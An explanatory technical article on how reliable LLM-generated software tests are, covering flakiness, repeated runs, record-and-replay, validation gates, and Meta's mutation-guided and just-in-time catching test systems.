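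Testing agents may operate an app as well as write code, but like these coding agents, they base each step on earlier results. Of the 30 repeat runs by Azevedo and colleagues, 25 agreed with the most common outcome for their scenario. They conclude that runs which reach a verdict agree, and that only the number of errors varies. The Wi-Fi test contradicts this, since it produced both a pass and two bug reports. It also took about 80 model calls per run, compared with 18 for a check of the status bar, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps.

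Some newer models may vary less from run to run. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which scores agents that build and change web applications, Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

### Flaky tests that models write

Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, looked at the tests themselves. They asked GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both from 2024, to extend more than 5,000 test files from four database systems. Three of the systems are open source. The fourth, SAP HANA, is a commercial product whose code the models can't have seen in training. The researchers ran each test 30 times to find the flaky ones:

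| Database system | Flaky among existing tests | Flaky among GPT-4o's passing tests | Flaky among Mistral's passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 | 5 of 1,678 | 6 of 1,773 |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 | 1 of 550 | 4 of 560 |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 | 6 of 52,276 |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 | 47 of 100,794 |

In every case, fewer than 1% of the tests were flaky, and most of the counts are too small for a firm comparison. The clearest difference is in DuckDB, where none of the existing tests were flaky and the two models added 89 flaky tests.

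Of the 115 flaky tests that the models wrote, 72 relied on an order that the database doesn't guarantee, all of them in DuckDB. For example, a test might run this query and expect "parser" before "parser-tools":

```sql
SELECT name FROM projects;
```

Without an `ORDER BY` clause, the database may return two rows in either order, so a test can pass for weeks and then fail even though the program hasn't changed. Another 12 tests made a lasting change, such as increasing a counter, that affected the next run. GPT-4o also wrote a test that draws 10,000 random numbers between −500 and 500, calculates how widely they are spread, and expects exactly 250. That is the correct value in theory, but the result from a random sample will usually differ slightly.

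GPT-4o wrote mostly the same flaky tests when the researchers had it repeat the work. Of its 42 flaky DuckDB tests, 37 reappeared the first time and 40 the second.

#### Flakiness copied from the prompt

A model that extends a test file tends to imitate the existing tests. Berndt and colleagues tested whether it also imitates their flakiness. They added an assertion that randomly fails half the time to every existing C++ test for SAP HANA and MySQL, then asked the models for more tests. GPT-4o copied the assertion into 69% of its new SAP HANA tests and 42% of its new MySQL tests. Mistral copied it into 78% and 58%. Usually, either all or none of the new tests in a file contained the assertion.

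Berndt and colleagues suspect that the models relied more on the prompt for SAP HANA because they knew nothing else about its code, but the researchers didn't test this. The experiment also exaggerates the risk, because an assertion that appears in every test of a file looks like a project convention. Still, the same thing happened without tampering. Nine of the 12 tests that left something behind came from a single SAP HANA file, where the models had reused a function that already made existing tests flaky. The researchers advise developers to fix flaky tests before showing them to a model.

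#### Risky patterns in agents' tests

Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared 179,732 Python test files from pull requests by coding agents with 24,941 from pull requests by people. Their program searched for code that often makes tests flaky, such as random numbers, clock readings, fixed waits, file access and network calls. It found an average of 0.44 such patterns per file from agents and 0.30 per file from people. The agents' average was 0.41 in a random subset of their files as large as the human set.

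Agents used random numbers or the clock more often (5.2% against 3.1%) and accessed files more often, while people used slightly more fixed waits. But opening a file doesn't make a test flaky. Longer files also contain more patterns, and a count per file doesn't correct for this. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a second stage, running 1,000 suspicious tests from each group 100 times, but report no results from it. Their figures therefore support a difference in coding habits, but the share of agents' tests that are flaky remains unknown.

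### How many runs expose a flaky test

If a test fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

For a test that fails 5% of the time, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. A 99% chance takes 90 runs. The numbers rise quickly for rarer failures:

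| Failure rate | Chance of exposure in 5 runs | Chance in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% | 5 | 7 |
| 15% | 56% | 99% | 19 | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 299 | 459 |

Berndt and colleagues ran each test 30 times, which is close to SAP's own practice. Thirty runs would miss about one in five tests that fail 5% of the time. They mention that a test generator at Meta ran each new test five times before showing it to developers, and five runs would miss more than three-quarters of such tests. A test that passes all 30 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

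If each of 20 tests independently fails 5% of the time on a correct program, the whole suite would fail about 64% of the time.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but often they aren't. If a test fails only when a shared server is busy, 59 runs in one quiet minute may all pass. Berndt and colleagues ran each test in an isolated container with fixed computing resources, which makes that kind of failure less likely to appear. Conversely, a test that leaves a counter changed can pass every time in a fresh environment and fail only when it runs twice in the same one.

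The same arithmetic applies to an agent that wrongly reports a bug in 5% of its runs, but checking the agent costs far more. In Azevedo and colleagues' experiment, the first attempt at a scenario cost about $1.62 and took 8.4 minutes on average. At those rates, 59 runs of a single scenario would cost about $96 and take more than eight hours.

### Saving the test or the model's answers

If a model writes different tests each time, the simplest remedy is to save one version and rerun it without the model. The saved test may still be flaky, and any wrong expected value in it will be wrong in every run.

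ARIA, a tool by Azevedo and colleagues, also lets testers store an agent's run as a script and replay it on a new version of the software, with a model judging only the final screen. This removes the variation in navigation and most of the model calls, but the verdict still depends on a model. Because the script stores the position of each tap, a redesign can break it, as with a conventional script.

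Another approach is to record the model's answers and reuse them. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that does this for agents in general. A developer marks every point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next, and Chronicle records the input and output at each point. In a full replay, it returns all the recorded outputs without calling a model, and it gave identical results in 20 repetitions. The experiment used simulated models, so it confirms that the replay mechanism works, but not how well it works with a live model whose answers vary.

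A full replay can't show whether a code change fixes a problem, because it never runs the changed code. In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a repair, Chronicle returns the model's recorded first answer but runs the new order-placing code live. This test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. When Chawla and Koul returned the recorded output at every point, the test failed on both.

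They also made 192 mutants of the repaired tools in six such incidents. The partly live tests detected 51 of them, and the full replay detected none. No test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 remaining mutants, mostly because each recording contains a single input. If a developer forgets to mark a call, that call runs live and its result can vary again.

People usually rerun a test because the program has changed, which makes recorded answers hard to reuse. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each answer under a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the entire request, so the recorded answer no longer matches if anything in the request changes. For an agent that reads an app's screen, even a clock in the corner could force a new model call. Chronicle instead matches answers by order, so the third call at a given point gets the third recorded answer, whatever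 the request contains. This works when the screen changes, but it could replay a tap on a button that has moved. Chronicle raises an error if the number of calls changes, but not if only their order does.

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder but doesn't claim that it can reproduce a hosted model's answers exactly. The recorder's "exact" mode only reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact repeat, such as a fixed random seed for every call, without running anything.

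### Repeating runs and pinning the version

If a model must take part in every run, repeating the runs at least shows how much the results vary. The researchers behind *Testuary* ran each test generator three times, and their model fees, including development, came to $1,102.45. But three runs are often too few to tell which of two tools is better. A common approximation for the number of runs that each tool needs is:

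```
n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²
```

With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two tools at the usual 5% significance level requires 9 runs per tool if the difference is 2 points and 36 if it is 1 point. These run counts match their figures.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two combinations on only three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. However, they reliably got a better program from three attempts than from one when they discarded any attempt that broke the task's rules and kept the best of the rest. CodaMosa gained from a higher temperature for a similar reason, since it could measure each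 test and keep the useful ones.

A verdict usually has no such measurement behind it, so a tester might take a majority vote instead. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs is right about 94% of the time. But if it is right 20% of the time, as in the five runs of the Wi-Fi test, voting lowers its accuracy to about 6%. Voting also can't correct an error that every run makes, such as GPT-5's reading of "colleagues".

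Pinning the model version means requesting a dated release instead of a general name that the provider may point to a newer model. This reduces silent changes, but the batch size on the server can still vary, and pinning works only until the provider retires the release. OpenAI plans to shut down `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. A team that runs its own copy of an open model can keep it indefinitely and can also use the batch-invariant kernels. Identical requests should then get identical answers, although a small change in a prompt's wording can still change the result.

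When a pinned model version is no longer available, the tests it wrote still run. But a test that needs the model to click or judge has to switch to another model, and the error rates measured with the old one no longer apply.

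## How are model-written tests checked before they are kept?

Most tools run each new test through a series of automatic checks, or *gates*, and discard it if it fails one, because a saved test keeps any mistake the model made. Gates are good at catching tests that are broken, unstable or redundant, but worse at catching wrong expected values, because the usual check for those relies on the current program being correct.

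### Six gates

Suppose a model has written 20 tests for `bump_version`. A tool with a full set of gates would ask six questions about each test:

1. Does it compile? In Python, most errors of this kind appear only when the test first runs.
2. Does it run to the end without crashing or hanging?
3. Do its assertions hold on the current program?
4. Does it pass every time when the tool repeats it?
5. Does it reach code that the existing tests miss?
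6. Does it fail on a mutant that the existing tests miss?

Meta's TestGen-LLM was an influential early system of this kind. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe how it added tests to the human-written test classes (groups of related tests) of the Instagram and Facebook apps. It used every gate except the mutant check, and it ran each test five times to find flaky ones. Engineers then reviewed the tests that passed.

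In an experiment on 86 test classes, the model wrote at least one test that compiled for 75% of the classes, at least one that also passed all five runs for 57%, and at least one that also added coverage for 25%. The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages of test cases, which greatly overstates the model's accuracy. During the later deployment, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts (4%) produced a test that passed every check. TestGen-LLM needed about 25 attempts per successful test, which is practical when failed tests are discarded automatically. It improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes it was used on, and engineers accepted 73% of its suggestions.

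Newer models get more tests through the early gates. Shi and colleagues recorded what happened to the 14,320 tests in their 2026 study, each of them a test file for one Java function:

| Reason for removal | Tests removed | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't compile | 1,437 | 12,883 |
| Crashed, hung or failed in another way | 761 | 12,122 |
| Expected a value that the program doesn't return | 623 | 11,499 |
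| Was only a placeholder | 1,073 | 10,426 |
| Unclassified | 97 | 10,329 |

The most common compilation errors were attempts to use private members of a class (446) and names the compiler couldn't resolve (432). All the placeholders came from Panta, one of the four methods tested, which outputs `assertTrue(true)` when it fails to produce a test. The share of tests lost also varied widely by model, at 13% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

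Shi and colleagues packaged each function so that it compiled on its own, which probably made the task easier. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, only 79% of the tests for whole classes compiled.

### Why a test should fail at least once

The coverage gate lets through tests that check nothing. One of TestGen-LLM's tests called a half-finished method and had a "TODO" comment where the assertion should have been. It passed every gate because it added coverage, but the engineer who reviewed it rejected it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier research that found coverage doesn't correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests.

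A passing test is evidence that a program works only if the test would probably have failed on a faulty program. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a function contains a fault, and a test would catch half of the likely faults. If the test passes, the chance of a fault falls to 11%:

```
P(fault | pass) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.11
```

The placeholder `assertTrue(true)` passes whether or not there is a fault, so the chance of a fault stays at 20%. A developer who has only ever seen a test pass can't tell from the results whether it can fail. People who write a test before the code avoid this problem because they see the test fail first.

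The mutant gate provides that failure for tests written after the code. A test that fails on one mutant can detect at least one fault, although it may miss other kinds.

### How ACH writes a fault and then a test for it

Traditional tools create mutants with fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and MuTAP uses mutants of this kind. According to *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), MuTAP shows the model the mutants that its tests missed and asks for better tests until no missed mutants are left.

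Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH) has a model write the faults as well, so that engineers can target a particular concern. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used it to guard against privacy bugs. It works as follows:

1. Engineers supply a description of the concern, such as an earlier privacy bug and the code change that caused it.
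2. A model reads a class and its tests, then writes a version of the class with a similar bug.
3. ACH compiles this mutant and runs the existing tests on it. If they fail, they already guard against the bug, so ACH drops the mutant.
4. The model judges whether the mutant behaves exactly like the original.
5. If it judges that they differ, it writes tests meant to fail on the mutant and pass on the original.
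6. ACH runs the new tests on both versions and keeps those that give the required results consistently.
7. An engineer reviews each test, with the mutant as an example of what it catches.

In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes written in Kotlin, a language used for Android apps. The model wrote 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests. The model judged that 4,660 of these differed from the original code, and ACH ended up with 571 tests.

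#### Mutants that change nothing

A mutant that behaves identically to the original is called an *equivalent mutant*. No test can detect one, and no algorithm can identify all of them. In ACH, 2,246 of the 9,095 mutants were textually identical to the original code. Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found 93 in which the model had only added a comment, such as one describing a bug that the code didn't contain.

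When the model judged equivalence by itself, 79% of the mutants it labelled equivalent really were, but it found only 47% of the equivalent ones. Using a simple program to first remove the added comments and discard identical copies raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mutants their model writes, which mostly either change the behaviour obviously or don't change it at all.

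Engineers never have to deal with the model's mistakes at this step. ACH wastes computing time looking for a test that can't exist if the model labels an equivalent mutant as different, and it loses a possible test if the model labels a real fault as equivalent. Neither mistake lets a bad test through, because ACH runs every test on both versions. A flaky test could still seem to catch an equivalent mutant by chance, which is one reason to repeat the runs.

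#### What the mutants added

Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so a coverage gate would have discarded them even though each catches a fault that the existing tests miss. Foster and colleagues also estimate that ACH's tests caught 15% of the mutants that behaved differently from the original code, compared with 2.4% for tests from TestGen-LLM, which only tries to raise coverage.

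Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 73%. They rated only 36% as possibly or definitely related to privacy, and accepted many others for different reasons, such as covering a tricky edge case. Acceptance shows that reviewers found the tests useful, but it doesn't measure how many real bugs the tests later caught.

Meta says in *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) that language models removed the barriers to using mutation testing on a large scale. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta is working to extend ACH to other languages and to concerns beyond privacy.

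### Which gate catches which invention

Different gates catch different kinds of hallucination:

| What the model invents | Example | Gate that usually catches it | How it can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function | `bump_minor("1.2.2")` | Compilation, or the first run in Python | The test defines its own fake version of the function |
| A rule about arguments | Passing the number 1.2 instead of the text "1.2.2" | Compilation, or the first run | The program accepts the argument but treats it differently from what the model assumed |
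| An expected value | "1.2.9" becomes "1.3.0" | Passing on the current program | The program makes the same mistake |
| An interface step | Pressing a "Publish" button that the page doesn't have | The first run on the app | The tool presses a similar button instead |

A placeholder invents nothing about the program, so it can pass until a mutant shows that it never fails.

Taherkhani and colleagues examined 100 invalid tests that models had written from task descriptions. Of these, 28 required behaviour that wasn't in the description, such as sorting a list in place when the function only had to return a sorted list. Another 19 used a wrong function or called one incorrectly, and 7 broke a stated rule about inputs.

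### Why the gates discard tests that find bugs

TestGen-LLM had no way to distinguish a wrong test from one that had found a bug, so it discarded every test that failed. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the "Regression Only Trap". Tests kept only if they pass on the current code can catch bugs introduced by later changes, but they can't find bugs that are already there. The paper therefore calls for tests meant to fail on a proposed change.

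A wrong test can pass even the mutant gate. The faulty `bump_version` described earlier turns "1.2.9" into "1.3.0", and a test that expects "1.3.0" passes the first five gates. If a mutant changes `if patch == 10` to `if patch == 11`, it fixes the bug for that input and correctly returns "1.2.10". The test fails on the mutant and therefore passes the last gate too.

The experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, in which a model wrote tests for code with injected faults, shows how much a tool would throw away. The full results cover 16,416 tests:

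| Result | Tests | What a normal gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Fails because of the fault | 626 | Discards it |
| Passes only because of the fault | 2,482 | Keeps it |
| Passes with or without the fault | 8,545 | Keeps it |
| Fails with or without the fault | 4,763 | Discards it |

Only 626 of the 5,389 failing tests (12%) had found the fault, so a person would have had to read eight or nine failing tests for each useful one. Because every program in the experiment had a fault, the share would be lower in ordinary code, which is mostly correct.

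Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected the program to raise an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. Reviewers could therefore start with new tests that expect an error in an ordinary situation.

### When the program changes

A test may also fail because it expects what the program used to do. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, studied this with small programs from a public collection. For each of eight models, they selected 100 Java and 100 Python programs for which all of the model's tests passed. They then edited each program in up to 14 ways. Five kinds of edit changed one line and altered the program's behaviour, for example by making a loop stop one step early. The other nine, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty branch, did not change its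 behaviour.

This produced 22,374 variants. A fresh session of the same model wrote new tests for each variant without seeing the original:

| Program | Tests that passed | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100%, by selection | 79.3% | 76.1% |
| Behaviour changed | 66.5% | 67.4% | 60.6% |
| Behaviour unchanged | 78.9% | 73.7% | 69.2% |

Of the 23,977 tests that failed after a change in behaviour, 23,737 (99%) passed on the original program. In one example, a program counted the distinct strings in a list, and an edit made it ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected 10, but the edited program printed 9.

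Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from their training instead of working out what the code does. This is plausible, since the programs were public, but the models might also have overlooked a one-line change or guessed the program's purpose from the rest of the code. The way the programs were selected may also explain part of the drop. The researchers kept only programs where a model's first tests all passed, and some tests in a second set might have failed even on the unedited program.

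Whether the 23,737 tests are wrong depends on whether the edits were intentional. Haroon and colleagues treated each edit as a new requirement, so they counted a test that expected the old behaviour as a mistake. If a programmer had made the same edit by accident, the test would have found a bug. Charoosaei and colleagues used similar small edits and called them faults. A gate that requires tests to pass discards the test in both cases.

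About 20% of the tests in Haroon and colleagues' experiment failed on the edited program and passed on the original, compared with 2.4% to 4.8% in Charoosaei and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Charoosaei and colleagues let the model revise each test up to six times to make it pass, while Haroon and colleagues allowed a repair only for tests with errors such as failed compilation. The two experiments also used very different programs, so the repair rules may not explain the whole gap.

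Having a model rewrite a test suite after every change is also wasteful. After a harmless edit, only 18% of the new tests ran the same lines as an earlier test. The new suites had lower coverage on average, so a developer would usually do better to keep the old tests and add to them.

### Checks that don't need a trusted program

Sometimes there is no program to run the tests on, or no reason to trust the existing one. A tool can then send the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

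*Semantic entropy* measures how much they disagree. The tool collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy from the share *p* of answers in each group:

```
H = - sum of p × log2(p)
```

If a model completes `bump_version("1.2.9") ==` ten times and every answer is "1.2.10", the entropy is 0. If five answers are "1.2.10", three are "1.3.0" and two are "1.2.91", the entropy is about 1.5, and the tool could discard the test or ask a person. According to *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), the original method used a model to decide which answers meant the same thing, and researchers have since adapted the idea to code. Exact values such as version numbers can be compared without a model. The entropy would also be 0 if all ten answers were "1.3.0", so a low score doesn't show that the answer is correct.

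#### How ConVerTest checks tests against programs

Taherkhani and colleagues' tool, ConVerTest, published in February 2026, combines voting with a second check. It receives only a description of the function:

1. The model writes the outline of each test, with the inputs but no expected results.
2. It completes each outline several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes several candidate programs from the description. It questions and revises each one, using the chain-of-verification technique.
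4. ConVerTest runs every test on every program and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It scores each group and takes a program from the best one as a reference. It discards every test that fails on this program.

The score rewards groups that pass many tests and groups with many members:

```
score = tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)
```

Taherkhani and colleagues tested ConVerTest on two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. A test counted as valid if it passed on the official solution, which ConVerTest never saw. The table shows the share of valid tests at each stage:

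| Problems | Model | Written in one step | After voting | After checking against programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5-mini | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma 3.3 | 35% | 51% | 90% |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 73% | 88% |
| LBPP | GPT-5-mini | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| LBPP | Gemma 3.3 | 38% | 53% | 84% |

The last step kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests and lowered line coverage and mutation scores by at most 2 percentage points. The abstract reports improvements of up to 39% in validity, 28% in line coverage and 18% in mutation score. The validity figure is Gemma's gain in percentage points from the last step on BigCodeBench-Hard, from 51% to 90%, while the gains in coverage and mutation score come from the earlier steps.

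Checking tests against programs accounts for much of the gain in validity. When the researchers removed voting, separate outlines and chain-of-verification, the remaining check still raised the share of valid tests on LBPP from 54% to 89% for Qwen3-Coder and from 38% to 76% for Gemma. The suites were less thorough, with Qwen3-Coder's covering 78% of lines, compared with 93% for the full tool.

#### When the samples share a mistake

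Agreement among candidate programs is useful when their wrong answers differ, because the correct answer then tends to be the most common. It fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose a vague description leads seven of ten candidate programs to turn "1.2.9" into "1.3.0", while three correctly return "1.2.10". Of the ten tests the model has also written, eight use ordinary version numbers and pass on every program, one expects "1.3.0", and one expects "1.2.10".

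Each group of programs passes nine tests, so the seven faulty programs score 9 × √7, or about 23.8, and the three correct ones score 9 × √3, or about 15.6. ConVerTest would therefore choose a faulty program as its reference, keep the test that expects "1.3.0" and discard the correct test.

Unclear descriptions can cause this kind of shared mistake. Taherkhani and colleagues traced 12 of their 100 invalid tests to ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. Across the two sets of problems, 9% to 16% of the tests ConVerTest kept were still invalid, though the paper doesn't report how many of those came from shared mistakes.

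Other tools replace some of the voting with a review. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), Nexus runs its tests on a program that a model wrote, and CANDOR's agents compare expected results with the specification. This comparison can catch the version-number mistake if the specification states that each part is a whole number.

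## Can a model tell a real bug from a faulty test?

TestGen-LLM and ACH throw away every test that fails on the current code, even if it failed because it found a bug. Faulty tests usually cause far more of these failures than bugs do, so someone has to sort through them to find the bugs. Models can do part of this sorting. In a large trial at Meta, they cut the number of failures that people had to read by about 70%, but the engineers who had written the code still decided which of the remaining failures were bugs.

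### Tests that are meant to fail

A *hardening test* passes on the current code and guards against later mistakes. A *catching test* fails on a change that a developer has just proposed, which may mean the change contains a bug. The developer can't commit a catching test with the change, because it would fail immediately, so they either fix the change or discard the test.

Harman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of catch:

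```
weak catch:    the test fails on the change
strong catch:  the test fails on the change, and it should
```

A weak catch that isn't strong is a false alarm. In its own trial, Meta also required the test to pass on the *parent*, the code before the change. Unless the test is flaky, the change must then have caused the failure.

Whether a test fails because of a bug or because the test is out of date depends on what the change was meant to do, so the code, the test and the error message can be identical in both cases. Suppose `bump_version` correctly turns "1.2.9" into "1.2.10", and a test expects this. A developer then proposes a change that makes the function return "1.3.0". If the change is titled "Parse versions faster", it has a bug, because a faster parser should give the same results. If it is titled "Go to the next minor version after nine", it does what the developer wanted and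 the test is out of date.

### How Meta guesses what a change is for

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from the purpose of each change. It has run in production since September 2025. Writing many tests for one change takes a lot of computing, so the system runs overnight on spare computers and covers only changes that a risk-scoring tool has flagged. A test is useful if it arrives before a human reviewer first responds, which Harman and colleagues estimate typically takes about eight hours.

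The *intent-aware* method has five steps:

1. A model reads the changed code, its title and its summary, and infers what the author wanted to do.
2. It lists the *risks*, meaning the ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. For each risk, the system builds a mutant of the parent that contains the mistake.
4. It generates tests that pass on the parent and fail on the mutant.
5. It runs these tests on the real change. Each failure is a weak catch.

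A test written to catch an imagined mistake may also catch a real one, even though the two rarely match exactly. For "Parse versions faster", the model might imagine a parser that cuts each part to one digit, so that "1.2.9" becomes "1.2.1" instead of "1.2.10". A test that expects "1.2.10" fails on this mutant and also on a change that returns "1.3.0".

A simpler method, called *dodgy diff* after Meta's term for a proposed code change, treats the change itself as the mutant without guessing its purpose. It looks for any test that passes on the code before the change and fails on the code after it. Such a test exists for almost every deliberate change in behaviour, so the method depends on a later step to remove the false alarms.

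### Five ways to get a failing test

Becker and colleagues compared these two methods with three that know nothing about the change. TestGen-LLM and ACH wrote ordinary hardening tests for the parent, which the researchers then ran on the change. The remaining method relied on coincidence. While ACH writes hardening tests for a new change, it also produces some that fail, and a few of these happen to pass on the parent. TestGen-LLM has two rows in the table because the researchers ran it with and without its usual coverage requirement:

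| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | – |
| TestGen-LLM, any passing test | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% | – |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Total | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% | |

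According to the paper's abstract, methods that use the code change produce four times as many weak catches as hardening tests and 20 times as many as coincidence. The fourfold figure holds only against hardening tests that had to add coverage or detect a mutant. Without that requirement, TestGen-LLM caught 3.6% of changes, almost as many as dodgy diff, which caught 4.0%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from inferring the author's intention. But the table counts failures, and Becker and colleagues don't break down the confirmed bugs by method, so the results don't show which method finds the most bugs.

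Between 11 November and 11 December 2025, 7,987 of the 8,797 tests from the two change-aware methods passed on the change. Becker and colleagues suggest using the passing tests as hardening tests. Meta (2026) points out that catching tests need no maintenance.

### Eight bugs from 41 questions

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team picked out promising weak catches and sent 41 engineers a short chat message asking whether they had intended the change in behaviour. Eight catches turned out to be real bugs. After analysing each case in detail, Becker and colleagues concluded that four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production. Two of the others led to extra protective code, and the engineers who wrote the last two changes abandoned them.

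Becker and colleagues report that eight of 41 weak catches (19.5%) were real bugs. One sentence in the paper gives seven bugs instead of eight, and another gives the share of serious bugs as 43%, which is three of seven rather than four of eight. Both figures are probably left over from an earlier count. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 10% to 34%. People had already selected these 41 catches, and real bugs are much rarer among all weak catches.

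In 2025, Harman and colleagues suggested that such tools should aim for a *precision* of at least 80%, meaning that at least four of every five alarms are real. They warned that engineers abandon testing tools that waste their time. In Meta's trial, four of every five alarms were false, yet the engineers lost little time. They received a message describing the behaviour that had changed, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false, and had to say whether they expected this. This was easy because they still remembered the change they had made and didn't have to read the test.

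Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, the 33 dismissals would have taken less than three hours in total, or about 20 minutes per bug. This excludes the time the researchers spent choosing what to send. Some questions also take much longer, such as whether a new order of elements in a large data structure matters. Becker and colleagues estimate that they could tolerate ten times as many false alarms per bug for a simple true-or-false question.

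A quick answer can be wrong, however. A developer who thinks of version numbers as decimals would confirm that they wanted "1.3.0", and the bug would go into production. Asking the author works well for accidental mistakes, but much less well when the author has misunderstood what the code should do.

### Models and rules as judges

Before anyone contacts an engineer, Meta's system uses two kinds of judge to score each weak catch from −1 (very likely a false alarm) to 1 (very likely a bug).

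One is an ensemble of models that includes Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model receives the test, the output of the failed run, the code change and the inferred intention. The ensemble produces two scores. For the first, Llama answers yes or no to whether the failure is unexpected, and the system converts the probability of its first token into a score. For the second, every model rates the chance of a bug as high, medium or low. The system converts these ratings to 1, 0 and −1 and takes the median, so one "high" and two "lows" give −1. Each model also writes a short explanation, which human reviewers see separately.

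The other judge, RubFake, contains no model. It searches the test, the change and the execution log for fixed patterns. Engineers developed the patterns by reading 600 weak catches in October and November 2025. These are some of the signs of a false alarm:

| Sign | Why the test is probably at fault |
|---|---|
| The test contains a faulty *mock*, a stand-in for another part of the program | Models often build mocks incorrectly |
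| The test expects a method to run a certain number of times or with certain arguments | This depends on how the code does its job, which the author may freely change |
| The test requires the same keys and values in the same order | The order is usually an implementation detail |
| The test inspects the program's own structure, or insists that a method is private | Such tests break whenever someone reorganises the code |
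| The test uses an undefined variable | The change probably removed it, or the model used it wrongly |
| The program reports that a method has no implementation yet | The engineer almost certainly left it unfinished on purpose |
| The test runner or web server failed | The infrastructure is at fault |

RubFake also looks for signs of a real bug, usually a change in behaviour that the author apparently didn't intend. For example, a value flips from true to false, or a list is suddenly empty, though no changed line directly affects it. A change that should only reorganise code, remove unused code or add logging is suspicious if it alters any existing result, as "Parse versions faster" did. Such a pattern raises the catch's score but doesn't prove there is a bug, whereas RubFake essentially eliminates a catch that matches a false-alarm pattern.

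The rules give repeatable results, and anyone can verify that a pattern is present, but deciding whether it indicates a bug still takes judgement based on experience. The models can take more of the context into account, but their answers vary and are harder to check.

The judges hardly agree with one another. Becker and colleagues measured how well they agreed on which of 531 catches were false alarms, using kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. The two model scores had a kappa of 0.20, although Llama contributes to both. RubFake's kappa with either of them was −0.07, slightly worse than chance. Becker and colleagues suggest that the judges complement each other by noticing different things, but low agreement could also mean that some of the scores are mostly noise.

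The paper compared the judges' scores for 150 catches on changes that reviewers had accepted with those for 106 catches on changes that authors had abandoned or reviewers had sent back. For the dodgy-diff tests, all three scores pointed to a real bug significantly more often on the abandoned or returned changes. For the intent-aware tests, only one of six comparisons was significant. The labels are also crude, since an accepted change can contain a bug and authors abandon changes for many reasons. The judges' scores seem to carry some information, but the paper overstates the evidence when it concludes that they agree strongly with human labels.

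### What a precision of 98% is worth

Becker and colleagues report that the models were more than 98% precise when they identified false alarms, and that discarding the lowest-scoring catches cut human review work by about 70%. Almost any judge could reach that precision, because almost every weak catch is a false alarm.

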